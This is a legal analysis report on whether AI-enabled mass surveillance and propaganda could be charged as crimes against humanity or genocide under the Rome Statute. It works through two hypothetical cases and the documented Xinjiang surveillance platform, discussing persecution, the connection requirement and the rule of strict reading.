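# Can AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance or Propaganda Be Prosecuted under International Criminal Law?

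## What international criminal law covers, and two test cases

Under international criminal law, courts try individuals for a few very grave crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. This law is separate from the rules on how states must behave. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) explains that when a state's agents commit one of these crimes, the state can be responsible under general international law and the agents can be personally responsible in a criminal court. The crimes exist in treaties and customary law independently of any one court, and many countries have written some or all of them into their own criminal codes.

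None of the treaties that define these crimes mentions artificial intelligence (AI), surveillance or the manipulation of opinion. An official who uses AI to watch a whole population or flood it with propaganda therefore commits an international crime only if doing so fits a definition written for other conduct.

### The courts and the crimes

Modern international criminal law starts at Nuremberg, where the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany in 1945 and 1946. The defendants argued that international law applied only to states. The judges answered that individuals commit these crimes, and that courts can enforce the law only by punishing them. The UN Security Council later set up two temporary tribunals, for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in 1994, which produced much of the case law on accomplices, persecution and incitement.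 The Rwanda tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, one of the people in charge of a radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsis.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is permanent. States adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, and the treaty took effect on 1 July 2002, as Bochnakian (2026), in *Resilient Justice*, recounts. It covers four core crimes:

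- Genocide is killing members of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, or doing one of four other listed things to them, with the intent to destroy the group in whole or in part.
- A crime against humanity is one of a list of grave acts, among them murder, imprisonment, torture and persecution, that someone commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population.
- A war crime is a serious breach of the law of armed conflict, such as deliberately attacking civilians.
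- Aggression is a leader's planning or launching of armed force by one state against another in manifest violation of the UN Charter.

Genocide and crimes against humanity matter most for surveillance and propaganda, because neither crime requires a war. War crimes are relevant when a system operates in connection with an armed conflict.

The ICC can try only natural persons, meaning human beings, so every charge must name a person rather than a ministry, a company or a piece of software. Some scholars have argued that sufficiently autonomous AI systems might one day be held criminally responsible for their own acts. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, sides with the majority who reject this idea, arguing that criminal guilt requires a mind capable of intent and a being on whom punishment has some effect.

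### How a prosecutor builds a charge

A charge has five parts: a listed act, the context around it, a mode of liability (the legal form of the accused's role in the crime), a mental element, and a court with jurisdiction. If any part is missing, the case fails, even if the harm was severe.

A recent case shows how they fit together. In 2025 the ICC convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader from Darfur in western Sudan, on 27 counts and sentenced him to 20 years. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, records it as the court's first conviction for gender-based persecution. The acts included murder, torture, rape and persecution, all listed in the Rome Statute. The context was a campaign by government forces and allied militias against villages in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. The judges held him responsible for beatings he carried out himself and executions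 he ordered. Sudan has never joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC could hear the case only because the Security Council had referred Darfur to it in 2005.

Context turns an ordinary offence into an international one. For crimes against humanity, the Rome Statute defines an "attack" as a course of conduct involving many of the listed acts, under the policy of a state or an organisation. The attack does not have to involve an army, and each accused does not have to carry out all of it. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that a single cyber operation can be enough if it forms part of a wider attack. They add that it is less certain whether customary law, which some national courts apply, requires a policy.

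A person can be liable for committing a crime alone, jointly with others or through someone else, for ordering, prompting or assisting it, or for failing as a superior to prevent or punish it. A crime against humanity normally requires that the person intended the act and knew it was part of the attack. Genocide also requires the aim of destroying the group, which judges may infer from circumstances, possibly including a hostile social media campaign.

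The ICC's jurisdiction usually depends on where the crime happened or on the nationality of the accused. The court also rejects cases that are not grave enough, judging by their scale, nature, manner and impact.

### Strict reading

Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must read the definition of a crime strictly and may not extend it by analogy. Where the wording is ambiguous, they must prefer the reading that favours the accused. The rule comes from the old principle of *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without law), under which people should be able to know beforehand what could send them to prison.

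A court can still apply existing law to new tools. Someone who hacks a dam's controls to drown a village has killed people, because the word "killing" was never limited to particular weapons. The late Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of the Yugoslavia tribunal said the test was whether existing law was "reasonably capable of applying" to the new circumstances, even if nobody had applied it to them before.

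Mass surveillance is not on the list of crimes against humanity. A judge could not count watching two million people as imprisonment because it is just as bad, since that would break the rule against extending crimes by analogy. The prosecutor has to show that the surveillance itself meets the definition of a listed crime, most likely persecution, or that it helped someone commit one. The list ends with an open category, "other inhumane acts", but that category covers only acts of a similar character that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health. Propaganda is in much the same position. Direct and public incitement to genocide is an offence in its own right, even if no genocide follows. Other propaganda can be prosecuted only if it is connected to another crime.

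Calling a statute "technology-neutral" can blur this line. Urs (2025), in *Introduction to the Symposium*, raised the concern that reading a statute this way might extend crimes by analogy. The concern is fair. It hardly applies to the hacked dam, but it is a serious objection to any attempt to treat surveillance or manipulation as criminal simply because they are dangerous.

### The ICC cyber policy

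The Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes, which the ICC prosecutor's office issued on 3 December 2025, is the most detailed official attempt to apply the Rome Statute to digital conduct. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major policy in which an international prosecutor has addressed how new technologies affect the prosecutor's work. Marko Milanović, a law professor and special adviser to the prosecutor, led the drafting, and the office published a draft for public comment in March 2025. The policy sets out how the prosecutor interprets the law, but it does not bind the judges. It also does not create new crimes or widen the court's jurisdiction, as CADE, a digital policy project, points out.

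The International Criminal Court's Office of the Prosecutor treats the Rome Statute as technology-neutral, so a prosecutor asks whether the elements of a crime are present, whatever means the suspect used, including AI. According to ASIL, the office recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and that it needs to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility.

Ordinary cybercrime, such as fraud, malware and unauthorised access to computers, remains a matter for national law unless it forms part of one of the core crimes or helps someone commit one. In CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, law professor Joanna Kulesza reads the policy as potentially covering operations that identify victims or incite violence, if they are part of a broader campaign of violence, persecution or armed conflict.

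Digital conduct can matter to a case in three ways. First, someone may commit a crime by digital means, as when a soldier publishes degrading pictures of prisoners of war. Second, someone may facilitate a crime by digital means. Whether the main crime is itself digital is "irrelevant", according to GMA Integrated News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*, which quotes the policy's final text. A programmer whose software finds the victims can be an accomplice to killers who use machetes. Third, digital conduct may be evidence. An official's posts may reveal intent, and a database's records may help show that a state policy existed, even if neither the posting nor the record-keeping was a crime.

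The prosecutor's office also said in its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) that conduct can be a crime under the Statute even if domestic law permits it. Its example was intrusive electronic surveillance that might amount to persecution. The office added that a system can be the means of a crime even when it works exactly as its makers planned and its owner has permitted its use. Otherwise most state surveillance could not be prosecuted, since governments generally legalise it first and the software generally works as intended.

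Between March and December the office changed its treatment of business. The draft's table of contents listed companies under cooperation, as partners who might hold evidence or expertise. The final text has a section on crimes "committed within the context of commercial activity", parts of which appear in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025). In that section, the office accepts that it cannot prosecute corporations, but says it will investigate individuals equally whether or not they acted in the course of business. It may also contact a company or an employee directly to put them on notice of their alleged involvement, prompt an internal inquiry, or urge them to stop. An engineer who carries on after receiving such a notice could hardly plead ignorance at trial. The final version also names conformity with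 human rights as a guiding principle and adds independence alongside objectivity and diligence.

Nobody has yet tested any of this in court. When the policy appeared, CADE knew of no public ICC case that focused on cyber-enabled crime. The office had received several outside complaints on the subject, and Wilmshurst and colleagues cite a 2024 Reuters report that the office was examining cyberattacks in Ukraine as possible war crimes.

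### What AI adds to surveillance and propaganda

Secret police kept files and governments produced propaganda long before computers, but the labour required limited both, so most people's files went unread and everyone got the same leaflet. AI reduces that labour. Software can compare and score the records of an entire population, and a language model (a program that generates text) can write a different message for each kind of reader.

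The first change has been documented in Iran. In March 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission reported that the Iranian authorities were using drones, facial recognition and a mobile app called Nazer to enforce compulsory veiling. Police and approved members of the public could use the app to report the licence plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman.

*Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examined a news site with ties to Russia. After the site began using AI tools, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and they were as persuasive as before in a survey experiment. Because the site still wrote for a general audience, the study is good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but weaker evidence about messages tailored to each recipient.

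### Two invented cases

This report uses two hypothetical cases, both adapted from scenarios in Coco's article, to test each part of a charge against the same facts. In the first, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnic and religious profile, and the government later uses the flags to round them up. In the second, an engineer at a state intelligence agency codes a social media algorithm to favour posts that incite violence against a minority, and riots follow. The numbers and most of the people below are additions to Coco's scenarios.

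In Case A, a state platform combines phone, travel, payment and camera records to give a risk score to each of the 2 million members of an ethnic and religious minority. It flags 20,000 of them, and police detain 12,000 of those without trial.

In Case B, a ministry uses a language model to write hostile messages about the same minority, tailored to the worries of different audiences. A recommender system, the software that decides which posts each user of a platform sees, delivers them to 5 million people. In some towns, members of the minority are then killed.

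Coco describes a "problem of many hands" in AI, where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to single out the one responsible. Each test case therefore includes four people.

| Person | Case A: surveillance | Case B: propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Orders the platform and approves the detentions | Orders the campaign |
| Operator | Runs the platform and passes flagged names to the police | Picks the audiences and releases the messages |
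| Engineer | Builds the scoring model as a state employee | Sets up the language model and tunes the recommender system as a state employee |
| Outside supplier | Manages a private firm that sells and maintains the camera and database software | Manages a private firm that sells and hosts the language model |

The minister and the operator are state users of the system, and the engineer is its developer. The supplier is an individual, because the ICC could not charge the firm.

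Case A clearly contains a listed act, the imprisonment of 12,000 people, but the police carry it out, and some of the four people in the table are more closely linked to it than others. The system also flags 8,000 people whom the police never detain, and scores 1.98 million whom it does not flag. The case has 2 million victims if scoring alone is a crime, but 12,000 if scoring is only a step towards detention.

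In Case B, the killings are the obvious listed act, and people other than the four commit them. It is unclear from the facts how many of the messages explicitly called for violence, or whether the killers had read them. A prosecutor would have to find out both, in a campaign where even neighbours may have seen different messages.

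## When mass surveillance is persecution

Case A has 2 million victims if the scoring itself counts as persecution, and 12,000 if it does not. Article 7 of the Rome Statute lists persecution, the severe deprivation of a group's fundamental rights, as a crime against humanity. If the prosecutor can charge only the imprisonment, the 1.98 million people whom the system scored but did not flag are not victims of any crime.

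Mass surveillance can count as persecution. But persecution, unlike the other acts listed in Article 7 of the Statute, must be connected to another listed act or to another crime that the ICC can try. Surveillance with no such connection will almost certainly fall outside Article 7, however intrusive it is.

The closest precedent comes from Timbuktu, in northern Mali, and did not involve computers. Two jihadist groups, Ansar Dine and Al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb, took over the city in April 2012. *Al Hassan* (Grey and Oosterveld, 2024) describes how the groups banned alcohol, music, smoking and every religious practice that departed from their reading of Sharia. An armed patrol and a larger Islamic Police force enforced the rules, and an Islamic Court could order floggings and amputations. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz was a senior member of the Islamic Police.

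In June 2024 the ICC convicted Al Hassan of religious persecution, torture and several other crimes. According to the ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024), the presiding judge told the court that the trial was not about Sharia or Islam in general. Opinio Juris' *The Role of Gender Persecution in the Al Hassan Judgment* (2024) quotes the finding that he contributed to persecution through his role in the police and in "the system of surveillance and punishment". Thompson notes in a comment on the sentence that persecution brought the longest term of all his convictions, ten years. In April 2026 the ICC (2026) issued a reparations order that deals separately with the harm to victims of persecution.

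### The attack

The attack behind a crime against humanity must be widespread or systematic, but it need not be both. "Widespread" concerns scale, usually the number of victims or the area covered. "Systematic" concerns organisation, so a string of unrelated crimes is not systematic. On the policy requirement, the Elements of Crimes, which the ICC's member states adopted to guide its judges, require the state or organisation to have actively promoted or encouraged the attack. A deliberate failure to act is enough only in exceptional circumstances.

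In July 2026, ICC judges applied these tests to Mitiga Prison in Tripoli, which an armed group called SDF/RADA controlled, in their decision on the charges against Khaled El Hishri (ICC, 2026). They found the attack widespread because the people running the prison had held a very large number of detainees over more than six years. They found it systematic because the detentions followed a pattern. Masked men typically handcuffed, blindfolded and beat people on arrest, and most prisoners then spent months or years without seeing a prosecutor or a judge. The judges cited the group's clear leadership, fighters, weapons and headquarters as evidence that it could carry out such an attack. At this stage they needed only "substantial grounds to believe" all this, a lower standard than proof at trial.

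Surveillance can be charged as persecution even if it is not one of the acts that make up the attack. In a separate opinion that the ICC (2024) issued with the *Al Hassan* judgment, Judge Tomoko Akane, one of the three judges in the case, wrote that the court first asks whether there was an attack and then whether each charged act was linked to it. The charged act does not have to follow from the policy behind the attack. So if mass arrests make up the attack, a prosecutor can add a charge of persecution by surveillance, provided the surveillance was linked to the attack.

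In theory, an attack could also be entirely digital. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor accepted this in its draft cyber policy, though it expected most attacks to mix digital and physical acts. ICC Forum's *Cyber-Attacks as International Crimes under the Rome Statute* argues that cyber-attacks alone can be international crimes if they are grave enough, and ASIL reports that under the final policy, people can commit the court's crimes entirely by cyber means. The idea of an entirely digital attack makes most sense for hacking that kills people.

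Mass surveillance can amount to persecution only if there is also another crime. A crime against humanity requires an attack made up of acts listed in the Rome Statute. Persecution is the listed act that surveillance is most likely to amount to, but it must be connected to another listed act or ICC crime. An attack consisting only of surveillance would lack that connection. A prosecutor might reply that one act of persecution can be connected to another, since persecution is itself on the list. But the connection requirement would then exclude almost nothing, and the rule of strict reading in Article 22 weighs against that interpretation.

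The policy requirement is easier to meet in Case A because the policy is the state's, so it doesn't matter whether the supplier's firm is an "organisation". That would matter if a company ran such a system for its own ends. The prosecutor's draft accepted that corporations could qualify in appropriate cases, as could hacker groups. Its test, which ICC judges had applied to the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, was whether the body has enough resources, means and capacity to bring about the course of conduct. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul took a narrower view in his 2010 dissent from the decision to open an investigation in Kenya, arguing that an organisation must have some of the characteristics of a state.

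Large technology firms might well pass the capacity test, but they would also need a policy of attacking civilians. Selling scoring software for profit is not a policy of imprisoning or persecuting anyone, even if the seller does not care how the buyer uses it. A company that ran its own guards and detention sites would be more likely to qualify. In most realistic cases the policy will belong to a government, and the question will be whether the company's managers were accomplices.

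### Which rights, and how severe the loss

Article 7(2)(g) of the Rome Statute defines persecution as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights", contrary to international law, because of the identity of a group. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* recounts the argument by Al Hassan's lawyers that only crimes under the Statute could count as acts of persecution, which would have excluded surveillance. Even Judge Akane, who read the persecution provisions more strictly than her colleagues, wrote in her ICC opinion that the underlying act need not be a crime.

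The Statute does not list fundamental rights. The rights named in the prosecutor's draft policy included privacy and family life, freedom of expression and participation in public affairs, along with life, health, food and water. One of the draft's examples, a campaign against an ethnic and religious group that involves mass electronic surveillance of every aspect of daily life, is close to Case A.

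Judges have since treated privacy in the same way. In July 2025 the ICC issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders over the persecution of women and girls. JURIST's *ICC issues arrest warrants for Taliban leaders over persecution of women* (2025) lists the rights concerned as education, privacy and family life, movement, expression, thought, conscience and religion. The Nuremberg Academy's *ICC arrest warrants against Taliban leaders* adds that, in the judges' view, the persecution went beyond direct violence. However, a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, and privacy was one of many rights at issue. No ICC conviction has rested on the loss of privacy alone.

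Severity separates persecution from an ordinary human rights violation. The best-known test comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's January 2000 judgment in *Kupreškić*, a case about the killing of more than a hundred Muslim villagers at Ahmići in central Bosnia. The trial judges defined persecution as the gross or blatant denial, on discriminatory grounds, of a fundamental right, reaching the same level of gravity as the other crimes against humanity. They also held that courts should consider the acts together and in context, because acts that are not inhumane individually may be inhumane in combination.

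The equal gravity requirement makes it difficult to prosecute surveillance as persecution, because it is hard to argue that reading someone's payment records is as grave as locking them up. The case is much stronger if judges assess the measures together, as the tribunal did in the trial of Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb regional leader. The judges found that denying Muslims and Croats jobs, free movement, proper judicial process and proper medical care was persecution when taken together, though hardly any of these measures would have been grave enough alone.

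The ICC does not have to follow the tribunal, and the Rome Statute has only the word "severe". But the trial judges in *Al Hassan* seem to have reasoned in a similar way. In a passage that Opinio Juris quotes, they described "daily numerous acts" by which the groups regulated how people in Timbuktu lived and worshipped. A defence lawyer would answer, with good reason, that violent public punishment stood behind those rules and that nobody in Timbuktu was suffering from observation alone. *Al Hassan* supports treating surveillance as part of a severe deprivation when punishment follows from it, but gives much less support to a case based on surveillance alone.

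If courts add up the losses, the consequences of surveillance matter more than the amount of data collected. Suppose members of a minority know that software logs every visit to a place of worship and that a high score brings the police. Some will stop praying in public, travelling or calling relatives abroad, so they lose freedom of religion and movement, and family life, as well as privacy. If the same system runs in secret and nothing comes of it, they lose only their privacy. An open system is therefore easier to charge as persecution than a secret one, even if the secret one collects more. To prove the losses, prosecutors would need witnesses who can say how their lives changed.

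### Lawful surveillance and surveillance of everyone

The deprivation must also be contrary to international law, and governments may lawfully limit the right to privacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, prohibits only arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Human rights bodies accept surveillance that has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that even bulk interception of communications can be lawful if there are safeguards at every stage. A minister facing a real terrorist threat could therefore make a credible argument that the surveillance was lawful.

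The defence gets weaker as the surveillance gets less selective. Bohlander's *The Global Panopticon* quotes the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Schrems* that laws giving the authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromise the essence of the right to private life. It also quotes a UN special rapporteur, who wrote in 2014 that collecting everyone's communications all the time was incompatible with existing concepts of privacy. Selecting people by ethnicity or religion also weakens the defence, because the Covenant separately prohibits discrimination on those grounds.

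Even a clear breach of human rights law is not automatically a crime under international criminal law. Akane made this point in her ICC opinion when discussing corporal punishment, reasoning that human rights bodies direct their decisions at states while the ICC punishes individuals. She was in the minority on corporal punishment, but her general point is hard to dispute. If a human rights court ruled against a surveillance law, the ruling would help a prosecutor show that the programme was illegal, but the prosecutor would still have to prove its severity.

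A national statute authorising the surveillance is no defence. The Nuremberg Charter of 1945 covered persecution whether or not it violated the domestic law of the country concerned, and in 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Nazi judges and justice officials who had enforced discriminatory statutes. JURIST's *ICC and ICJ urged to hold Taliban institutions accountable for international crimes* quotes the ICC's finding that Taliban leaders had deprived women and girls of their rights "through decrees and edicts". A statute can help the prosecution because it is good evidence of a state policy. The lack of one also helps, because surveillance with no legal basis is unlawful under the Covenant.

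The perpetrator must target people because of their group, on political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious or gender grounds, or on other grounds universally recognized as impermissible under international law. The political ground is broad enough to cover journalists whom a government watches because of what they write, as well as dissidents.

But many systems record everybody, so a defendant could argue that they don't single anyone out. The Taliban warrants partly answer this argument. According to JURIST, the Taliban had restricted the freedoms of the entire population, but the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that women and girls faced harsher restrictions because of their gender. Similarly, Grey and Oosterveld point out that the dress code in Timbuktu applied to both men and women, but men were almost never punished for breaking it. In a case about a national camera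 network, a prosecutor would therefore look at what happens to people after they are recorded, such as whose scores go up, whom the police stop and who cannot board a train.

A whole population can also be the targeted group. All three judges in *Al Hassan* agreed that the jihadists had targeted the people of Timbuktu as a whole on religious grounds, because they regarded the residents as "ignorant" and not real Muslims. Similarly, a government that watches all its citizens to root out disloyal opinions might be targeting them on political grounds. A government that records everyone's car journeys to collect road tolls would not be, so the objection succeeds in that case.

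AI makes the targeted group harder to identify. A scoring model that never receives a person's religion as an input can still raise the score of anyone who visits certain buildings, avoids certain foods or phones certain countries. "High-risk cluster" is not a listed ground for persecution, but if the features closely track religion, a prosecutor can argue that the cluster is a religious group under another name. *Al Hassan* gives some support, since the judges accepted that targeting people for failing to follow religious precepts can be religious persecution. It is harder to prove that the officials knew what the model was doing and intended it.

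### The connection requirement

The Nuremberg Charter covered persecution only when it was connected with another crime that the tribunal could try, and the Rome Statute has a wider version of the same rule. Gavira Díaz and Petrossian (2025), in *Same Genus, Different Intent*, see the Statute's definition as reflecting the historical difficulty of treating persecution as a standalone crime. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on legal drafting, kept a connection requirement in its draft articles on crimes against humanity because a wide range of discriminatory practices might otherwise come within the definition, an explanation that Akane cites in her ICC opinion. For instance, keeping a minority out of universities and public jobs is unlawful discrimination, but it is not persecution at the ICC without a connected crime.

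The *Al Hassan* judges disagreed about what must be connected with another crime. Judges Kimberly Prost and Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua held that the persecution as a whole must be, so the prosecutor need not link each deprivation of rights to a crime. They were concerned that a stricter reading would make persecution a mere add-on to other offences. Judge Akane would have required a connection for every act. She therefore excluded the dress code and the detention of women who broke it, because she saw no connection to a crime for which Al Hassan was responsible. She thought her colleagues' reading made the requirement meaningless.

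This disagreement would matter in surveillance cases. On Prost and Mindua's reading, a programme covering 2 million people can be persecution of all of them if the programme as a whole is connected to mass detention. On Akane's reading, the prosecutor has to show that connection for each person, even those the police never approached. The prosecutor's draft policy adopted the broader view that the persecution as a whole needs a factual link to at least one listed act or ICC crime.

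The precedent for that view is weak. It became the majority reading through the vote of Judge Mindua, who would have acquitted Al Hassan of all charges on the ground of duress. Judges Prost and Akane, who convicted him of persecution, disagreed with each other about the connection requirement. Both sides dropped their appeals in December 2024, so the ICC's Appeals Chamber never ruled on the question in this case.

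Outside the ICC, persecution may not need to be connected with other crimes. The trial judges in *Kupreškić* held that customary international law does not require this connection, and that the Rome Statute was narrower than custom on this point. A national court could follow them if it applies customary law rather than a copy of the Rome Statute.

A defendant might also argue that surveillance is only preparation for a crime, not a crime in itself. The usual examples make this argument easier to raise. Just Security's *The Rome Statute in the Digital Age* describes a hypothetical regime that uses spyware and AI analysis to map an ethnic minority's leaders, after which the security services carry out mass arrests, torture and targeted killings. Here the surveillance matters mainly because of the violence that follows.

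People under surveillance lose their privacy when the state collects and uses their data, whatever the police do later. The requirement that persecution be connected to another crime also assumes that the two are different things. If the surveillance led to the arrests, that link satisfies the requirement and does not show that the surveillance wasn't persecution. The argument that surveillance is only preparation for a later crime is strongest for data that the state gathers and never uses. Even if this argument succeeds, the people who ran the system may still be accomplices to the arrests.

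### Imprisonment, other inhumane acts and apartheid

Three other acts listed in Article 7 could apply to a surveillance campaign, and none of them has to be connected with another crime.

| Listed act | What the prosecutor must prove, besides the attack | Where it works better than persecution |
|---|---|---|
| Imprisonment, Article 7(1)(e) | Imprisonment or another severe loss of physical liberty, in breach of fundamental rules of international law | The police detain people, whatever group they belong to |
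| Other inhumane acts, Article 7(1)(k) | Great suffering, or serious injury to body or health, through an act similar in nature and gravity to the others on the list | The watching itself causes severe and provable mental harm |
| Apartheid, Article 7(1)(j) | Inhumane acts meant to maintain an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another | The system keeps one racial group in lasting control of another |

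Imprisonment is the simplest charge because the prosecutor does not have to prove discrimination or argue about how severe the loss of a right was. The charge may also cover some confinement outside prison. If software at every checkpoint blocks a person from leaving home or a small district for months, a court could call that a severe loss of physical liberty. An ordinary travel ban would probably not qualify.

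The category of "other inhumane acts" is the most tempting label for digital harm. The prosecutor's draft suggested that it might cover hacking and leaking the most sensitive personal information, such as records of psychological or reproductive treatment. According to Just Security, victims of mass surveillance in Xinjiang, in western China, have described severe psychological harm, such as permanent intimidation and humiliation. At trial, prosecutors would need medical evidence of harm well beyond general unease about cameras, and proof that the accused intended to cause it.

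Bohlander, who has served as an international judge in the Cambodian and Kosovo courts, would go further. He argues in *The Global Panopticon* that wholesale data gathering should be a candidate for a new category of crime against humanity, because it injures political rights directly, whether or not it also harms anyone's body or mind. He thinks a case based on physical or mental harm may still be possible, but he treats the loss of privacy and free expression as a wrong that the traditional crimes were not designed for. States could add such a crime by amending the Statute, but Article 22 prevents judges from creating one.

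Apartheid fits a narrower set of facts, in which surveillance maintains a whole system of racial domination. South Africa's pass laws used documents that the police could demand at any time to control where Black people could live and travel. AI makes this kind of control cheaper. The prosecutor must still prove inhumane acts comparable to the other crimes against humanity listed in the Statute. The parties would also argue over whether an ethnic and religious minority is a "racial group", a term that the Statute does not define. No international court has yet convicted anyone of apartheid.

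### Case A against each element

The attack is the strongest part of the case. Detaining 12,000 people without trial counts as multiple commission of a listed act if the detentions breached fundamental rules, for example because nobody gave the detainees reasons or brought them before a judge. The victims are civilians. The minister ordered the platform and approved the detentions, which shows a state policy. The number of detainees makes the attack widespread, and the regular flow of names from the platform to the police is good evidence that it was systematic. The prosecutor would not need an exact count before trial, because the ICC judges held in the El Hishri decision that the number of victims stated in broad charges is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

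Targeting by group identity is nearly as clear, because the platform scores only members of one ethnic and religious minority. This also makes the programme hard to defend as a proportionate security measure, since the ministry selected people by ethnicity and religion before it knew anything about their conduct.

The severity of the deprivation varies among the 2 million people. The 12,000 detainees lost their liberty, which a court would readily find to be a severe deprivation. For the 8,000 whom the system flagged but the police did not detain, the case is good if the flag led to repeated questioning or kept them from travelling. The remaining 1.98 million lost their privacy in their phone, travel, payment and camera records all at once, because of their ethnicity and religion. A court would probably not call that loss severe unless the prosecutor showed that they knew of or feared the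 surveillance and gave up worship, travel or contact with others as a result.

The connection requirement would be easier to meet than the severity requirement. On Prost and Mindua's reading, the whole platform is connected to the detentions, so the prosecutor can include everyone whose loss was severe enough. Akane's reading clearly covers the 20,000 people the platform flagged. For the others, the prosecutor would argue that the ministry could find those 20,000 only by scoring all 2 million. The defence would reply that a low score kept a person out of detention, so it is odd to connect that score with the crime.

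A careful prosecutor would charge imprisonment of the 12,000 and persecution of the whole minority. If the judges decided that scoring alone was not severe enough, the persecution charge would cover only the people the police detained or harassed, and the imprisonment charge would stand. The prosecutor would still have to prove that each accused knew of the attack, which may be much harder for the engineer or the supplier than for the minister.

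### If the police detain nobody

Now suppose the platform produces the same 2 million scores and 20,000 flags, but the police never act on them. The ministry has still collected the data because of ethnicity and religion, and it has still broken the Covenant. If people know about the platform and have changed how they live, the loss may even be severe. But there is no imprisonment and, on these facts, no other listed act. The connection requirement fails on both readings, since Prost and Mindua also required the persecution to be connected with a crime. Without persecution, there is no course of conduct made up of listed acts, so there is no attack and the ICC could not convict anyone.

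Small changes in the facts would alter this conclusion. If soldiers were killing members of the same minority in another province, and the platform was part of the same campaign, the surveillance could be connected to those murders even though it did not help to commit them. On the broader reading, a single connected crime might be enough, because the persecution of many people could then supply the multiple acts that an attack requires. On Akane's reading, the prosecutor would have to connect the scoring itself to the killings. If a high score automatically confined people to their homes, the prosecutor could charge a severe loss of physical liberty, which would also provide the connected act. Proof that the officials intentionally caused serious mental injury might provide it too, under the category of other inhumane acts.

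A national court that applied customary law and followed *Kupreškić* could skip the connection requirement. It would still have to find that scoring people was as grave as imprisoning or torturing them, and with no arrests, confinement or proven injury, it very probably would not.

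## Surveillance in Xinjiang, Mexico and Afghanistan

Case A is invented, but the Chinese government has run something very like it in Xinjiang. Two other real cases resemble it less. In Mexico, a university research centre argues that spyware attacks on journalists were part of a wider campaign of persecution. The ICC has issued warrants for persecution in Afghanistan, where the Taliban have put tens of thousands of cameras on the streets of Kabul, but the warrants may have little to do with the cameras.

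### How the Xinjiang platform works

More than half of Xinjiang's roughly 25 million people are Uyghurs, Kazakhs or members of other mainly Muslim peoples. In 2014, after several deadly attacks that it blamed on Uyghur separatists, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign. The police later built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools records on residents and flags people for officers to check on. According to Just Security, the records come from checkpoints, phone scans, facial recognition cameras and spyware that the authorities forced people to install. Praying at a mosque or downloading WhatsApp could be enough to get someone flagged. The platform then automatically alerted the security services, who could question the person, detain them or send them to a "re-education" camp.

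Researchers learned much of this from a phone app that officials used to enter data and receive tasks. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy, and Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse-engineered it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Officials recorded details about each person, down to their height and the colour of their car. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams and people who seldom spoke to their neighbours. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, or someone drove a car registered to another person, an official received instructions to investigate and report back.

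The code shows what the police could do with the app, but not how many people they flagged or what happened to them. Leaked police records provide some of that information. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published several in November 2019 as the China Cables. One bulletin covers a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang. The police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. Another bulletin reports that the platform had found more than 1.8 million users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, and that the police were to investigate 40,557 of them one by one. Those proportions are fairly close to Case A's.

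Human Rights Watch later analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Only about one entry in ten mentioned terrorism or extremism. One woman was listed for links to a "sensitive country" because she had received four calls from a foreign number.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people the camps held. The usual estimate of a million or more is extrapolated from partial leaks and small sets of interviews, so a court would not accept it without further proof. Local records are stronger evidence. Police files from Konasheher county, which the researcher Adrian Zenz published in 2022, indicate that more than 12 per cent of adults there were in a camp or prison in 2018.

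### The UN assessment and China's reply

The UN human rights office published its own assessment in August 2022. Its staff interviewed 40 people, including 26 who had been detained or had worked in the facilities, and compared their accounts with satellite images, Chinese laws and leaked files that the staff judged highly likely to be genuine. The office concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place at least between 2017 and 2019, and that it "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The office was assessing a state, named no suspects and did not apply the criminal standard of proof.

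China replied with a 131-page document, which the office published with the assessment. The government blamed disinformation by "anti-China forces". It described the camps as vocational centres for people at risk of extremism and said all of them had graduated by the end of 2019. Chinese officials have also said that public cameras and big data are used for ordinary crime prevention and target no ethnic group.

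The counter-terrorism argument has some basis, since attackers killed dozens of people at a market in Ürümqi, the regional capital, in May 2014. But it does little to explain why the police would detain someone over four phone calls. The vocational argument fails if people could not leave, and none of the former detainees the UN office interviewed said they had been free to go.

### Xinjiang against the elements

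Xinjiang meets the elements at least as well as Case A does. The mass detentions count as the attack, and police bulletins about whom to send to the camps are very strong evidence of a state policy. Documents record the connection between the surveillance and another listed act, and for the Aksu detainees they record it by name. That should satisfy even Judge Akane's stricter reading of the connection requirement.

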